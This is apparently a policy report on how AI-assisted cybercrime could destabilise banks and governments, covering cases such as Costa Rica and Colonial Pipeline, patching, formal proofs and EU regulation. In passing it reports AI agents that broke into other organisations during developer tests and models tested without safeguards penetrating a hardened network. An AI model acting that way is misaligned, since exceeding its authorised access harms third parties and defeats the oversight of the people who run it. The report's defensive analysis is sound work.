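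Backups deal with the earlier stages if firms can restore systems from them quickly enough. Bailey's letter urges firms to be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", which means rebuilding them on empty machines in case the attacker has tampered with everything else. This can take months, as it did for Ireland's health service in 2021. A bank would have better equipment and more reason to hurry, but even a fortnight would be far longer than the outage of several days that worries European supervisors.

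Corrupted records would probably frighten people more than an outage would. Customers may forgive a bank for being unable to show them their balance for a few days, but not for losing track of how much they have. Staff would have to work out when the tampering began before they could trust any backup, and other banks might refuse to deal with the bank in the meantime.

Shops can also fall back on cash, banks can make their most urgent payments by hand, and authorities can extend deadlines or close a market for a day. These measures work well only for a short time and a small share of payments. No bank has enough staff to type in millions of payments a day, and many shops and customers no longer keep much cash.

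Specialised software is the least certain of the protections. In its May post, the IMF described closed, industry-specific financial programs as harder to attack than open-source software, but expected this advantage to erode quickly. Adrian and colleagues write that AI is less effective against systems built for a single institution, but they also write in the same Note that advanced models can find and exploit flaws in old or specialised code that few human attackers understand. Each statement could be true of different systems, but a bank can't safely assume that obscurity will protect it. Its specialised programs also run on ordinary operating systems and cloud services, so an attacker may be able to stop them without understanding them.

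All these protections work better in calm markets. In April a European markets regulator told Insurance Journal that a cyber incident could coincide with a reassessment of asset prices. Bailey wrote in his letter that investors were borrowing more to buy shares whose prices were already high. Many of them would have to sell quickly if prices fell, so a payments failure that banks could have handled in a quiet year might set off the forced sales the IMF described. An attack is therefore more likely to trigger a crisis that was already possible than to create one in a healthy system. A gang with no knowledge of bond markets could attack at such a time by chance.

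Damage could also build up slowly. The Banco de España thinks repeated attacks could reduce banks' profits by raising their security and borrowing costs, and by weakening the companies that owe them money. The banks would then have less money to absorb other losses. This is the most plausible way for criminals to harm the financial system, because it requires no coordination and fits the rise in minor intrusions this autumn. It is also the least like a sudden crisis, and supervisors would have years to respond.

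### Why poorer countries have more to fear

Banks in poorer countries often use the same operating systems and cloud services as banks in rich ones, but have less money and fewer specialists to protect them. Adrian and colleagues add that these banks rely more on small firms for specialised software, and that such firms can be slower to issue patches. An unusual program may therefore be harder to attack at first, but its flaws may stay unpatched for longer. Banks in poorer countries also have less access to the best defensive AI. Project Glasswing still left out most of the world after it expanded in June.

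Small economies are also more concentrated. If a country has only five large banks and three of them use the same supplier, one break-in at that supplier could stop most of the country's electronic payments. The attackers might not even have chosen the country, since agents looking for weak systems will find many of them in places that cannot afford better security.

The central bank is also less able to rescue the banks there. A central bank can create its own currency but not dollars, and frightened savers in a country with a history of inflation often want dollars. If it creates a lot of money to support the banks, the currency may fall, which would make imported food and fuel more expensive. The country could then need foreign help within weeks, possibly from the IMF.

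A national crisis of this kind might barely affect the world economy, but it would be severe enough for the people living through it to satisfy the consequence premise. A criminal gang could also cause one more easily than it could cause a collapse of American or European finance. Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after a ransomware gang disrupted its tax and customs systems, years before criminals had AI agents that could carry out most of an attack.

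## How cyber attacks could destabilise governments

A country becomes unstable when its government can't deliver essential services, when much of the public stops believing officials, when the losers reject an election result, or when it slides into conflict with another state. A minister resigning over a data leak is part of ordinary politics. A cyber attack could contribute to any of these four conditions, but something else would usually have to go wrong as well.

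| Outcome | What an attack would have to do | What else would have to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Essential services fail | Stop wages, healthcare or fuel for weeks | Backups fail, and staff cannot do the work by hand |
| The public loses trust | Cause failures that people notice | Officials give explanations that are false or that nobody believes |
| The losers reject an election | Stop people voting or damage the record of votes | The result is close, and the loser exploits the doubt |
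| States come into conflict | Hit something a government feels it must avenge | Leaders blame the wrong state, or act before they know |

Criminals have already interrupted essential services on a national scale, most severely in Costa Rica.

### Costa Rica, 2022

On the night of 17 April 2022, the Conti gang attacked Costa Rica's Ministry of Finance. The ministry shut down the systems that people used to file taxes and clear goods through customs. The next morning it blamed "technical problems" and did not immediately admit the attack. Conti demanded $10 million, and later $20 million, not to publish taxpayers' records. It also attacked other ministries, the weather service and a provincial electricity company.

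CCDCOE's *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, a summary by a NATO-accredited research centre, lists 27 public institutions among the targets. It cites a foreign trade association's estimate that the economy lost about $125 million in the first 48 hours. That is about a third of Costa Rica's output over two days, so the estimate almost certainly includes trade that was delayed rather than lost. The attack did cause delays, though. Customs staff went back to paper, and business groups warned in early May that a backlog of containers could soon paralyse foreign trade.

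The attack came after Costa Rica had elected a new president but before he took office. The outgoing president, Carlos Alvarado, thought the hackers wanted to "threaten the stability of the country in a transition situation", according to The Record's *Costa Rica’s new president declares state of emergency after Conti ransomware attack* (2022). Rodrigo Chaves took office on 8 May and declared a national emergency the same day. Conti then threatened to overthrow the new government, and Chaves said the country was at war.

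After the Conti gang's attack, Costa Rica's finance ministry could not update the state payroll, so it paid public employees by repeating old payments. Some received too little, and about 3,000 education workers received nothing. Teachers protested in the streets until their unions reached a deal with the government, and the constitutional court upheld more than 200 complaints about unpaid wages. On 31 May another gang, Hive, attacked the fund that runs the public hospitals, and doctors lost access to medical records. WIRED's *Conti's Attack Against Costa Rica Sparks a New Ransomware Era* reported that hospitals had to reschedule more than 30,000 appointments.

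The government refused to pay either gang. With help from Microsoft, the United States, Israel and Spain, it restored tax filing on 13 June and customs on 24 June, almost ten weeks after the attack began.

Conti disabled much of a small state's administration without modern AI agents, but it did not bring down the government. Chaves took office on time, served a full term and handed over to an elected successor in May 2026.

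### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on one of the company's office systems, and by 6:10 the company had shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline. Its chief executive told Congress that the attackers had locked office systems, and that staff shut the pipeline down themselves because they did not know how far the malware might spread (Blount (2021), in *Testimony of Joseph Blount*).

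Drivers then made the shortage worse. By 11 May, 71 per cent of filling stations in Charlotte, North Carolina, had run out. Mississippi officials blamed any shortages on panic buying, not on the shutdown itself, according to NewsNation's *Government removes highway restrictions as east coast states weather fuel shortages* (2021). This is plausible, because a rush to fill up can empty stations even when deliveries are normal. If cars are half full on average and use a tenth of a tank a day, drivers normally buy a fifth of a tank every two days. If they all fill up within two days instead, they buy an average of half a tank each, which is two and a half times normal sales.

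The federal government tried to move fuel by other routes. *The Biden-Harris Administration Has Launched an All-of-Government Effort* (White House, 2021) describes longer working hours for tanker drivers, a one-week exemption from some fuel standards and a search for spare capacity on ships and railways. *Statement by Press Secretary Jen Psaki on Restart of Colonial Pipeline* (Psaki, 2021) announced that officials had also let one company carry fuel between American ports without meeting the usual shipping rules.

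Colonial had paid a ransom of about 75 bitcoins, then worth $4.4 million, on 8 May. It restarted the pipeline on the evening of 12 May, but the shortage continued. Two days later, 87 per cent of stations in Washington had no fuel. In June the Department of Justice seized 63.7 of the bitcoins, whose value had fallen to about $2.3 million.

The gang, DarkSide, seems to have caused more trouble than it wanted. On 10 May it posted a statement calling itself apolitical and saying, "Our goal is to make money, and not creating problems for society." It promised that in future it would check the companies its partners wanted to attack, according to Fortune (2021). Experts saw the statement as a sign that the scheme had gone wrong (Insurance Journal's *Colonial Pipeline Ransomware Attackers Say They Seek Cash, Not Chaos* (2021)).

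The shutdown was also a political problem for President Biden, whose administration spent days publicising its efforts to get fuel back to filling stations (Red Deer Advocate, *Biden team aware of political perils from pipeline shutdown*). In September 2016, an accidental leak in the same company's pipeline had similar effects, with panic buying and shortages in six states. A brief fuel shortage caused by criminals affects a government much as one caused by a leak does, except that voters may ask why nobody stopped the criminals and whether they will come back.

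### The American outages of November 2026

People can also lose confidence when no attack has happened. On Friday 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded all flights in the United States for more than four hours. Officials said that new cables at an FAA site in Arkansas had flooded an older system with data. The following Monday, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed online transactions at several large banks, and United Airlines had a separate fault. On Tuesday, an update took some of Apple's services offline, Marriott's customers could not sign in, and a classified network at the National Security Agency slowed down during maintenance. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) lists these failures and the cause given for each.

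Cash machines had also stopped working, and *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (Kitson, 2026) describes widespread unease and speculation about attackers and uncontrolled AI. On 18 November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told a congressional committee that the outages were not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack, though he accepted that their timing raised fair questions. By then the administration faced growing criticism of its response, according to *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (Chiacu, Alper and Stone, 2026).

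Chance alone can produce a cluster like this. If each weekday had an independent one-in-three chance of a newsworthy failure at some large company or agency, a run of four or more weekdays with such failures would begin about twice a year. Clusters are more likely when failures share a cause. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious* that officials linked the outages to routine maintenance and patching. If the officials were right, efforts to protect computers from attack helped cause failures that people mistook for attacks.

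But the public had little way to check. Costa Rica's finance ministry had also blamed technical problems in 2022, when criminals were responsible. The American explanations are better supported, because companies with no obvious reason to protect the administration gave similar accounts of their own failures. However, Skinner notes that the Department of Agriculture did report a cyber security incident around this time. One real attack makes it harder for officials to reassure people that the other failures were technical faults.

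Terrorists could exploit this uncertainty with little effort. Even a group that cannot break into any system could claim responsibility for an airline's software fault, and the airline might need days to disprove it. In the meantime, people might hoard fuel or withdraw money. Press accounts of the November outages describe worry, but nothing comparable to the petrol queues of 2021, so suspicion alone did little practical harm that week.

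### Disputed elections

An attacker can make people doubt an election without changing any votes. Suppose a candidate wins by 10,000 votes, but the electronic voter list failed in one city and 20,000 people went home without voting. If three-quarters of them would have voted for the loser and the rest for the winner, their votes would have wiped out the lead. Officials could recount the paper ballots, but a recount would not show how the people who went home would have voted. A court would have to let the result stand or order a new election, and either decision could anger roughly half the voters.

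This is unlikely, because the attacker would have to hit the right city in a close election, polling stations would have to lack a printed voter list, and the losing side would have to reject the court's decision. An extortionist would gain little from disrupting an election, though a gang might do so by accident if it locked a city's computers the week before the vote. A foreign state or an extremist would have more reason to try.

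In May 2014 hackers damaged the computers of Ukraine's election commission days before a presidential election. They also planted a false result, which staff removed before it reached the commission's website. A group calling itself CyberBerkut claimed responsibility, and Britain later linked that name to Russian military intelligence. The real winner took more than half the vote, so there was little doubt about the result, but the same attack could have been much more dangerous in a close election.

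The timing of an attack would matter as much as the attackers' skill. The American outages began nine days after the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. If flights, banks and email had failed on polling day, losing candidates could have blamed the failures for their defeat, and officials would have needed several days to find out what had happened.

### Finding out who attacked

Attribution means finding out who carried out an attack. Investigators often identify the malicious program within hours or days, but they may need much longer to identify the group that used it, and longer still to learn whether a government gave the order. The NotPetya attack of June 2017 came with a ransom demand, which made it look like the work of criminals. Britain and the United States publicly blamed the Russian military almost eight months later, though they may have known sooner.

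An attacker's motive is a poor guide to whether an attack is criminal or political. Conti asked Costa Rica for money, which suggests an ordinary crime, but it had also declared its support for Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Experts told the cybercrime news site Krebs on Security (2022) that the attacks seemed to be part of an effort to rebrand, because Conti's declaration had lost it the goodwill of Ukrainian criminals and somebody had leaked months of its internal messages. Conti could have had all three motives at once.

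Ransom payments can leave better evidence, because an extortionist has to give the victim a way to pay. Investigators traced the bitcoins Colonial paid through the currency's public record of transactions. Attackers who only want to cause destruction don't have to leave a payment trail.

AI agents will probably make it harder to identify who is behind a cyber attack. Investigators recognise some groups by their habits and homemade tools, and these clues become less useful if criminals and spies all use the same agents. The tool reportedly used against the European Commission in October, for example, is popular with both criminals and spies. Developers' records can help, as Anthropic's did with the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, but not if the attacker runs an open-weight model.

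More crime would also mean more false accusations against states, even if investigators became no less accurate. Suppose that criminals carry out 95 of every 100 serious attacks and states carry out five, and that investigators' early guesses are right 90 per cent of the time in both cases. They will blame a state for about 14 attacks and be wrong about nine or ten of them. If AI multiplies the criminals' attacks by ten and the states' attacks stay the same, investigators will blame a state about 100 times and be right only four or five times. In practice, they would investigate an attack on a power grid much more thoroughly than one on a shop, and states probably carry out a larger share of the worst attacks. But a government used to blaming a rival state for most attacks could easily be slow to adjust.

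### From a crime to a conflict

Suppose two countries are arguing over a border when a ransomware gang based in one of them cuts off electricity in the other's capital in January. Intelligence officers in the attacked country think the rival government was probably involved but need three weeks to be sure, while the opposition demands an answer by the evening. The president orders hackers to disable a railway in the rival country. The rival government had nothing to do with the gang, so it sees the railway attack as unprovoked and retaliates.

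Waiting is also risky, because if the rival did order the attack and hid behind the gang, it might conclude from three weeks of silence that the method works. Leaders have to weigh that risk against the risk of punishing an innocent state, and the pressure to decide quickly makes both mistakes more likely.

Three days after the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, President Biden said there was no evidence that Russia's government was responsible for the attack, but that it had some responsibility to deal with a gang on its territory. This let the United States put pressure on Russia without accusing it of an act of war. The approach works best when the harm is small enough for the public to accept a measured response, and it would be much harder to take after a winter blackout that killed people.

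The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) warns that AI agents could make cyber attacks harder to attribute and leave less time to respond. The report summarises a one-day meeting in July 2025 of about fifty experts from universities, companies and government. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, funded the work and co-hosted the meeting. The report uses phrases such as "broadly agreed" and gives no vote counts.

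The experts broadly agreed that AI had so far improved attackers' existing methods without transforming them, partly because the old methods were still profitable. Many also thought agents were too unreliable for long tasks, though even brief periods of autonomy might speed up attacks. The warnings about attribution and escalation are the Federation's own wording, not a stated consensus. The participants also did not endorse its policy options, which include rehearsing crises involving AI agents.

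The reassuring part now looks much less convincing. Anthropic disclosed the Claude Code extortion scheme a month after the meeting, and agents can now finish much longer tasks than they could then. The warning about escalation looks more relevant than it did, but no publicly known attack by criminals using AI has led to a confrontation between states.

### What states have survived

Governments have survived severe cyber attacks. WannaCry disrupted more than 600 organisations in England's National Health Service in May 2017, but a researcher stopped its spread on the first evening, and the worst of the disruption lasted about a week, according to *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*. In October 2021 an attack disrupted petrol sales across Iran. The head of Iran's civil defence blamed the United States and Israel, but this did not start a war, and the government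 stayed in power.

Attackers have also gained little politically. Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for several hours in December 2015, and the NotPetya malware did heavy damage there in 2017. Ukraine did not give in, and Russia launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. One reason cyber attacks achieve so little is that victims repair their systems, so the pressure on them fades. Cyber attacks also make poor threats, because an attacker who reveals its capabilities helps the victim defend against them. People may also blame the foreign attacker and rally behind their own government.

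This record is a good reason to doubt that one attack, even a serious one, would bring down a stable government. It is less useful for judging the risk to a weak government, or the effect of many serious attacks in the same month, because there have been few such cases.

### Many attacks at once

Recovery slows down when criminals attack more agencies than repair teams can restore at once. Suppose a government has five repair teams, and each needs two weeks to restore one agency. If criminals attack five agencies, all of them will be working again in two weeks, but if they attack 27, as in Costa Rica, the last will have to wait 12 weeks. The harm can grow even faster than the delay, because a family that can manage without one month's wages may not manage without three.

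Costa Rica recovered from its cyber attack partly because foreign governments and Microsoft had experts available to help. If gangs with AI agents attacked ten small countries in the same month, all ten would ask the same few governments and companies for help. Private help could run short too, since security firms were already turning victims away in October 2026.

Simultaneous attacks could also remove the substitutes that governments rely on. After the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, American officials turned to lorries, ships and railways, and allowed lorry drivers to work longer hours. The longer hours would have achieved little if another gang had disabled the haulage companies' booking systems, and drivers could not have paid for fuel if the card network had been down.

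However, gangs have little reason to arrange this. They compete with each other, attack when they are ready and want their victims to be able to pay. More attacks would therefore probably cause a steady stream of local failures, with many occasionally falling in the same week by chance. This autumn, attacks rose sharply, firms ran out of staff and a series of outages frightened Americans, yet no government lost control of its country. This is only limited evidence that governments could withstand more attacks, because many of the autumn attacks were minor.

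The danger is probably greatest in countries where the government is already fragile. Costa Rica had well-established courts and elections, and when it failed to pay its teachers, they marched and went to court. It also had no army. In a country with a recent history of coups, a gang that locked the army's payroll for two months might do far more political damage than Conti did in Costa Rica, even if the gang didn't know or care whose wages it had stopped.

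## Whether technical defence can keep up

Before a criminal group can disrupt wage payments, it has to break into a computer, usually through a weakness that somebody could have fixed. AI has made such weaknesses easy for both attackers and defenders to find, and it also helps defenders fix them. The offence-defence balance, or how easy it is to attack relative to defending, now depends heavily on whether attackers exploit a weakness before defenders fix it.

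### The period of exposure

A system is exposed from the moment an attacker can use a flaw until the defender fixes it. If a company installs every patch 30 days after its release, and attackers need 20 days from the release to build a working exploit, the company is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day and the company still takes 30 days to patch, it is exposed for 29 days, almost three times as long.

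| When attackers have an exploit | Exposure if patched after 30 days | After 11 days | After 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days after the patch | 10 days | None | None |
| 1 day after the patch | 29 days | 10 days | None |
| 7 days before the patch | 37 days | 18 days | 8 days |

The company would have to patch in 11 days to get back to 10 days of exposure. The bottom row shows a zero-day, where the company would need some other protection for a week even if it patched overnight.

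Recent experience looks more like the bottom row than the top one. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports Google's estimates that attackers first exploited a flaw an average of 63 days after its patch in 2018, one day before it in 2024 and seven days before it in 2025. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) concludes that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists. The average covers only flaws that attackers used, and a few used secretly for months before a patch could lower it considerably. Most of the fall also came before AI agents could build exploits reliably, so AI is speeding up an existing trend.

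Meanwhile, defenders were getting slower. The security company Eclypsium quotes a yearly study by the American telecoms firm Verizon, which looked at flaws that the US government knows attackers have exploited. Organisations fully fixed 26 per cent of them in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before, and the median time for a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. Verizon said that organisations often have more flaws to patch than they have time for, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026).

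Security Point Break (2026) reports that defenders fixed 63.7 million instances of vulnerabilities, about 30 per cent more than the year before. One flaw on a thousand computers counts as a thousand instances. But the total number of instances rose from 296 million to 527 million, so the share fixed fell from roughly 17 to 12 per cent, if the fixed and total counts cover the same systems. As CPO Magazine points out, the data end in October 2025, before the AI advances of 2026.

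Security Point Break also cites a count of only 161 distinct vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in the first half of 2025. A company that fixed those first would have removed much of its risk with a small part of the work. That approach may become less reliable if AI makes exploits easier to build, because criminals ignored many other flaws when building an exploit took rare skill.

### Why attackers may gain more at first

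An attacker needs only one weakness to get in. Suppose a company has 200 machines reachable from the internet, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of having an unfixed flaw on a given day. The chance that at least one has a flaw is 63 per cent. Halving the risk on every machine still leaves a 39 per cent chance. An AI agent can check all 200 at little expense, try an exploit as soon as it has one, and move on if it fails.

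Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects attackers to gain more from AI than defenders in the short term, Martin reported in September. An attacker's agent can tell whether an exploit worked, and automated tools do well with such clear feedback. Defenders often don't get it, because after a quiet week they can't tell whether a new security rule worked or nobody attacked.

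Defenders also work on live systems, where a faulty patch can cut off remote staff and a badly written rule can stop part of the business. Chismon thinks some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence that caused the same outage. A person therefore has to weigh each risky action and answer for it, which limits how fast defenders can act.

A group of experts consulted in the United States also expected attackers to benefit more in the near term. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes this to AI shortening key stages of an attack and making sophisticated exploitation easier. It also finds no widely accepted way to measure AI's cyber abilities, so statements about the balance between attackers and defenders, including these two, are expert judgements rather than measurements.

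Some defensive work does have a clear test of success. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes repeated rounds in which one AI team attacks a system and another repairs it. A repair has worked if the attacking team can no longer get in. This test answers part of Chismon's objection, but it cannot show whether the repair has broken something that customers or staff depend on.

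### What defenders can do that attackers cannot

A software maker can search its code for flaws before anyone else has a copy. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, recommends using AI to do this before new code goes into service. One successful search can protect every customer, whereas an attacker who finds the same flaw still has to break into each customer separately.

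Defenders are already finding flaws on a large scale. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The volunteers and companies that maintain the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in one month. British officials told Expert Insights, in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*, that the government was finding flaws that would once have taken weeks or months to discover.

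These searches help most if the supply of flaws is limited. Suppose today's best model can find 100 flaws in a program and the maker fixes 90 before release, leaving ten for an attacker with the same model to find. If next year's model can find another 50, the maker has to search again before attackers get that model. Schemes such as Project Glasswing therefore have to give defenders early access to each new model.

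The number of patches released is a poor measure of safety, because patches protect only those who install them. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI uncovers flaws that have built up over decades, The Record reported. Each patch also alerts attackers to a flaw in every system that lacks it, so a record number of patches can make organisations that don't install them less safe.

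Once an attacker is inside a system, the odds shift towards the defender, because one alarm may be enough to end a long attack. This autumn's AI tools were easy to detect, although Martin reports that the NCSC has warned that future tools may be stealthier. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes how AI could help strengthen systems, investigate suspicious activity and respond to it. Its aim is to help defenders "retain" an advantage, which is more optimistic than Chismon's view because it implies that they already have one.

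Britain plans to go further with a programme called Cyber Shield. Futurescot describes the NCSC's vision, in which "red" agents look for weaknesses while "blue" agents detect and contain intruders at machine speed. Chismon accepts that nobody yet knows how to make such independent action safe enough, and advises organisations not to wait for it.

### What machine-checked proofs cover

A mathematical proof can rule out a precisely described kind of software flaw, which no amount of searching can do. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude, working with a company called Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are ready-made code that programmers include in their own products.

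The work began with existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs and check for crashes. These tests can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, since there are more possible inputs of just 100 bytes than atoms in the observable universe. The researchers turned 239 tests into mathematical statements that the program would finish without crashing or misusing memory for any input under 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq, a program that checks proofs, confirmed each one. Rocq rejects any proof with a gap in it, so the results don't depend on trusting Claude's reasoning.

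EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the project took a few weeks. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs are about 180 million lines long. It also reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes for them.

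The guarantees apply only to the parts of each library that the tests reach, and only to a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor. They don't cover programs that do several things at once, libraries that load while a program is running, or faulty hardware. Most servers and office computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model, though that gap is narrowing. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, Leip (2026) presented a proof covering a complete x86 program in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*.

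A proof's guarantee also depends on the software the program runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, published on kirancodes.me, describes a test of a data-compression program that had been proved correct with Lean, another proof checker. The test found a memory flaw in the Lean software on which the program ran, and the proof had not covered that software.

The hardest part of formal verification is deciding what to prove. A bank's website could show one customer another's statement without crashing or misusing memory, and so could still satisfy every property in Anthropic's project. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that errors like this, which break unwritten rules about how software should behave, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*,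 therefore wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to name the properties they have proved. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is describing correct behaviour.

Some software already has an exact description of what it should do. Claude also proved that part of the Linux kernel follows the published standard for a compression format, which is a much stronger result than showing that it won't crash. There is no such standard for a hospital's booking system.

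Proofs are the best reason to think that defence could win in the long run. Better models will find flaws that today's models miss, but they cannot find flaws that a proof has ruled out. However, proofs would have done little against this autumn's attacks. The NCSC's examples of weaknesses that AI can find in minutes are a forgotten key and an unprotected connection between programs, and a proof about a compression library would not remove either.

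### Measures against a faster attacker

Most official advice deals with ordinary weaknesses of that kind. The NCSC's December guidance starts with systems connected to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If the company with 200 exposed machines took 150 of them off the internet, the chance of an opening would fall from 63 to 22 per cent. Removing machines from the internet works even against undiscovered flaws. Staff can still reach these systems from home through a separate login that keeps strangers out.

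The NCSC wants organisations to patch any system that stays online within hours of a fix being released. Once attackers have an exploit, each day saved in patching reduces exposure by a day. Patching quickly risks installing a faulty update, like the one CrowdStrike released in 2024. A company can reduce that risk by updating a few machines first and keeping a quick way to undo the change, though this takes some time. If nobody can patch or monitor an old system, the NCSC advises replacing or removing it, and assuming until then that an intruder may already be inside.

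Patches do not stop an attacker who logs in with a stolen password. The NCSC therefore recommends passkeys, which are secrets stored on a phone or computer. A passkey works only with the genuine website, so a user cannot type it into a fake one. Where passkeys are not available, a second check, such as a code from an app, makes a stolen password less useful.

Separating networks limits the damage after a break-in. If payroll, email and factory machinery have few connections between them, an intruder on one employee's laptop has to break in again to reach the others, and may set off an alarm each time. After the Zero Energy tests, no company should rely on such barriers alone, but even delaying an intruder gives defenders time to respond.

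That time can be very short. The attacker who hit the Argentine healthcare organisation needed 90 minutes, so an analyst who read the alert the next morning would have been too late. Software can cut off a suspicious machine in seconds. The NCSC suggests judging automatic actions by their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Locking one laptop does well on most of these criteria. If software wrongly locked one in a thousand of a company's 5,000 laptops each day, five people a day would be inconvenienced, but the same error rate on intensive-care equipment would be unacceptable.

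Backups let a victim recover when other defences have failed, provided that staff have practised restoring them and the attacker cannot reach them. Verizon found that nearly 70 per cent of ransomware victims did not pay, and that the median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875, according to Insurance Journal. Better backups may be one reason, though they don't help when the attacker threatens to publish stolen data.

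### Replacing weak cryptography

The mathematical flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December need a different remedy. An organisation has to find every place where it uses the old algorithms, switch to the newer standards, and then turn the old ones off. Both ends of a connection need the new software, so a bank cannot finish before its partners do. Some old devices may never be able to switch.

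Switching to a new encryption method protects only messages sent afterwards. Somebody who copied encrypted messages last year can keep them until decrypting them becomes practical, so organisations whose information must stay secret for many years have the most reason to switch soon. Newer methods can fail too, as Mythos Preview's attack on the HAWK signature scheme showed. One precaution is to use an old and a new method together, so that an attacker has to break both.

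For most small organisations, ordinary cybercrime is a more urgent threat than methods of breaking cryptography. No gang is known to have these methods, and suppliers will make much of the change to new algorithms through ordinary software updates. A dental practice that installs its updates will get most of the benefit without knowing which algorithms it uses.

### "Nearly everything" and a step change

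On 24 November, Kris B and colleagues wrote that good practice could prevent "nearly everything" the NCSC had seen. A week later, the NCSC described a major step change in AI's offensive capability and told organisations to reassess their risk.

The two statements are compatible because the first is about attackers using cheap or older models against familiar weaknesses, while the second is about the Astra models, which testers ran without safeguards. KBY Technologies quotes the NCSC as warning that the test was not proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". But the agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that fall short of the government's security standards.

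The November claim may not hold for long. Zero Energy's network was built to good practice, but the Astra models still got in. Monitoring the network and responding quickly might still stop such attacks, since the NCSC expects them to be detectable.

Even now, organisations fully fix only 26 per cent of the flaws that attackers are known to use, so many attacks that "can be prevented" will succeed. The NCSC's sample also leaves out undetected intrusions, and good practice may have been less effective against those.

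The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027. A company that takes 43 days to patch could probably get much faster by then, because patching speed mainly depends on staff, priorities and testing. Replacing a twenty-year-old production system would probably take longer.

### Organisations left behind

If some organisations defend themselves better, criminals may attack others instead. In May 2025 the NCSC warned of a growing divide between organisations with the resources to defend themselves and those without (Electronic Specifier, *NCSC warns that AI will lead to more cyber attacks*). According to the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed to AI that uncovers long-standing weaknesses.

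Hospitals struggle to patch within hours because they run around the clock, and some of their equipment may need the manufacturer's approval before anyone changes its software. Councils struggle too, because a small technical team may look after separate systems for housing, schools, taxes and elections. Both can still protect patients and residents when a patch is late by dividing their networks into isolated sections and rehearsing how to work without computers.

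Small firms may be easier to protect than their size suggests. A shop that rents its email and accounting software from a large provider gets patches automatically, along with the protection of a security team it could never afford itself. If many shops use the same provider, however, they will all stop working when the provider fails. Most are probably still better off renting, because an ordinary break-in is much more likely than the failure of a large provider.

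Industrial systems are harder to protect. Owners expect machinery to last for decades, and stopping a water plant to install an update is itself risky. Assured (2025) quotes the NCSC's warning of an increased threat to essential services, particularly from poorly secured industrial technology. The best protection for such equipment is often to keep it off the internet and keep manual controls working, which requires staff who still know how to use them.

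Software maintained by volunteers limits how quickly everyone who uses it can fix flaws. If a maintainer has time to fix five flaws a week and receives 20 reports a week, 150 will be waiting after ten weeks. Glasswing produced a similar queue this spring. AI can draft the repairs, as it did in the proof project, but a maintainer still has to check that each one doesn't break the many programs that use the library. The companies that sell those programs could pay for this work, and they have good reason to, because even a bank that installs patches within an hour has to wait for the volunteer to release them.

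## What governments can do

Governments can arrest gang members, forbid victims to pay ransoms, make water companies spend money on security, and order a company to withdraw an AI model. Their powers over AI models are new and mostly untested, but some of their methods against criminal gangs have a track record going back years.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU AI Act limits capability and access by making developers of the most advanced models assess and reduce serious risks, including help with cyber attacks. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the office can first demand documents, then test the model or send in independent experts, and finally order the developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. The Commission can also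 fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

The European Commission calls talks with developers its "first tool of choice". By 6 December it had only asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's incidents, in which their agents broke into other organisations during tests. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Act exempts research, but lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The first big case might therefore depend on the scope of the research exemption, which has little to do with criminal misuse.

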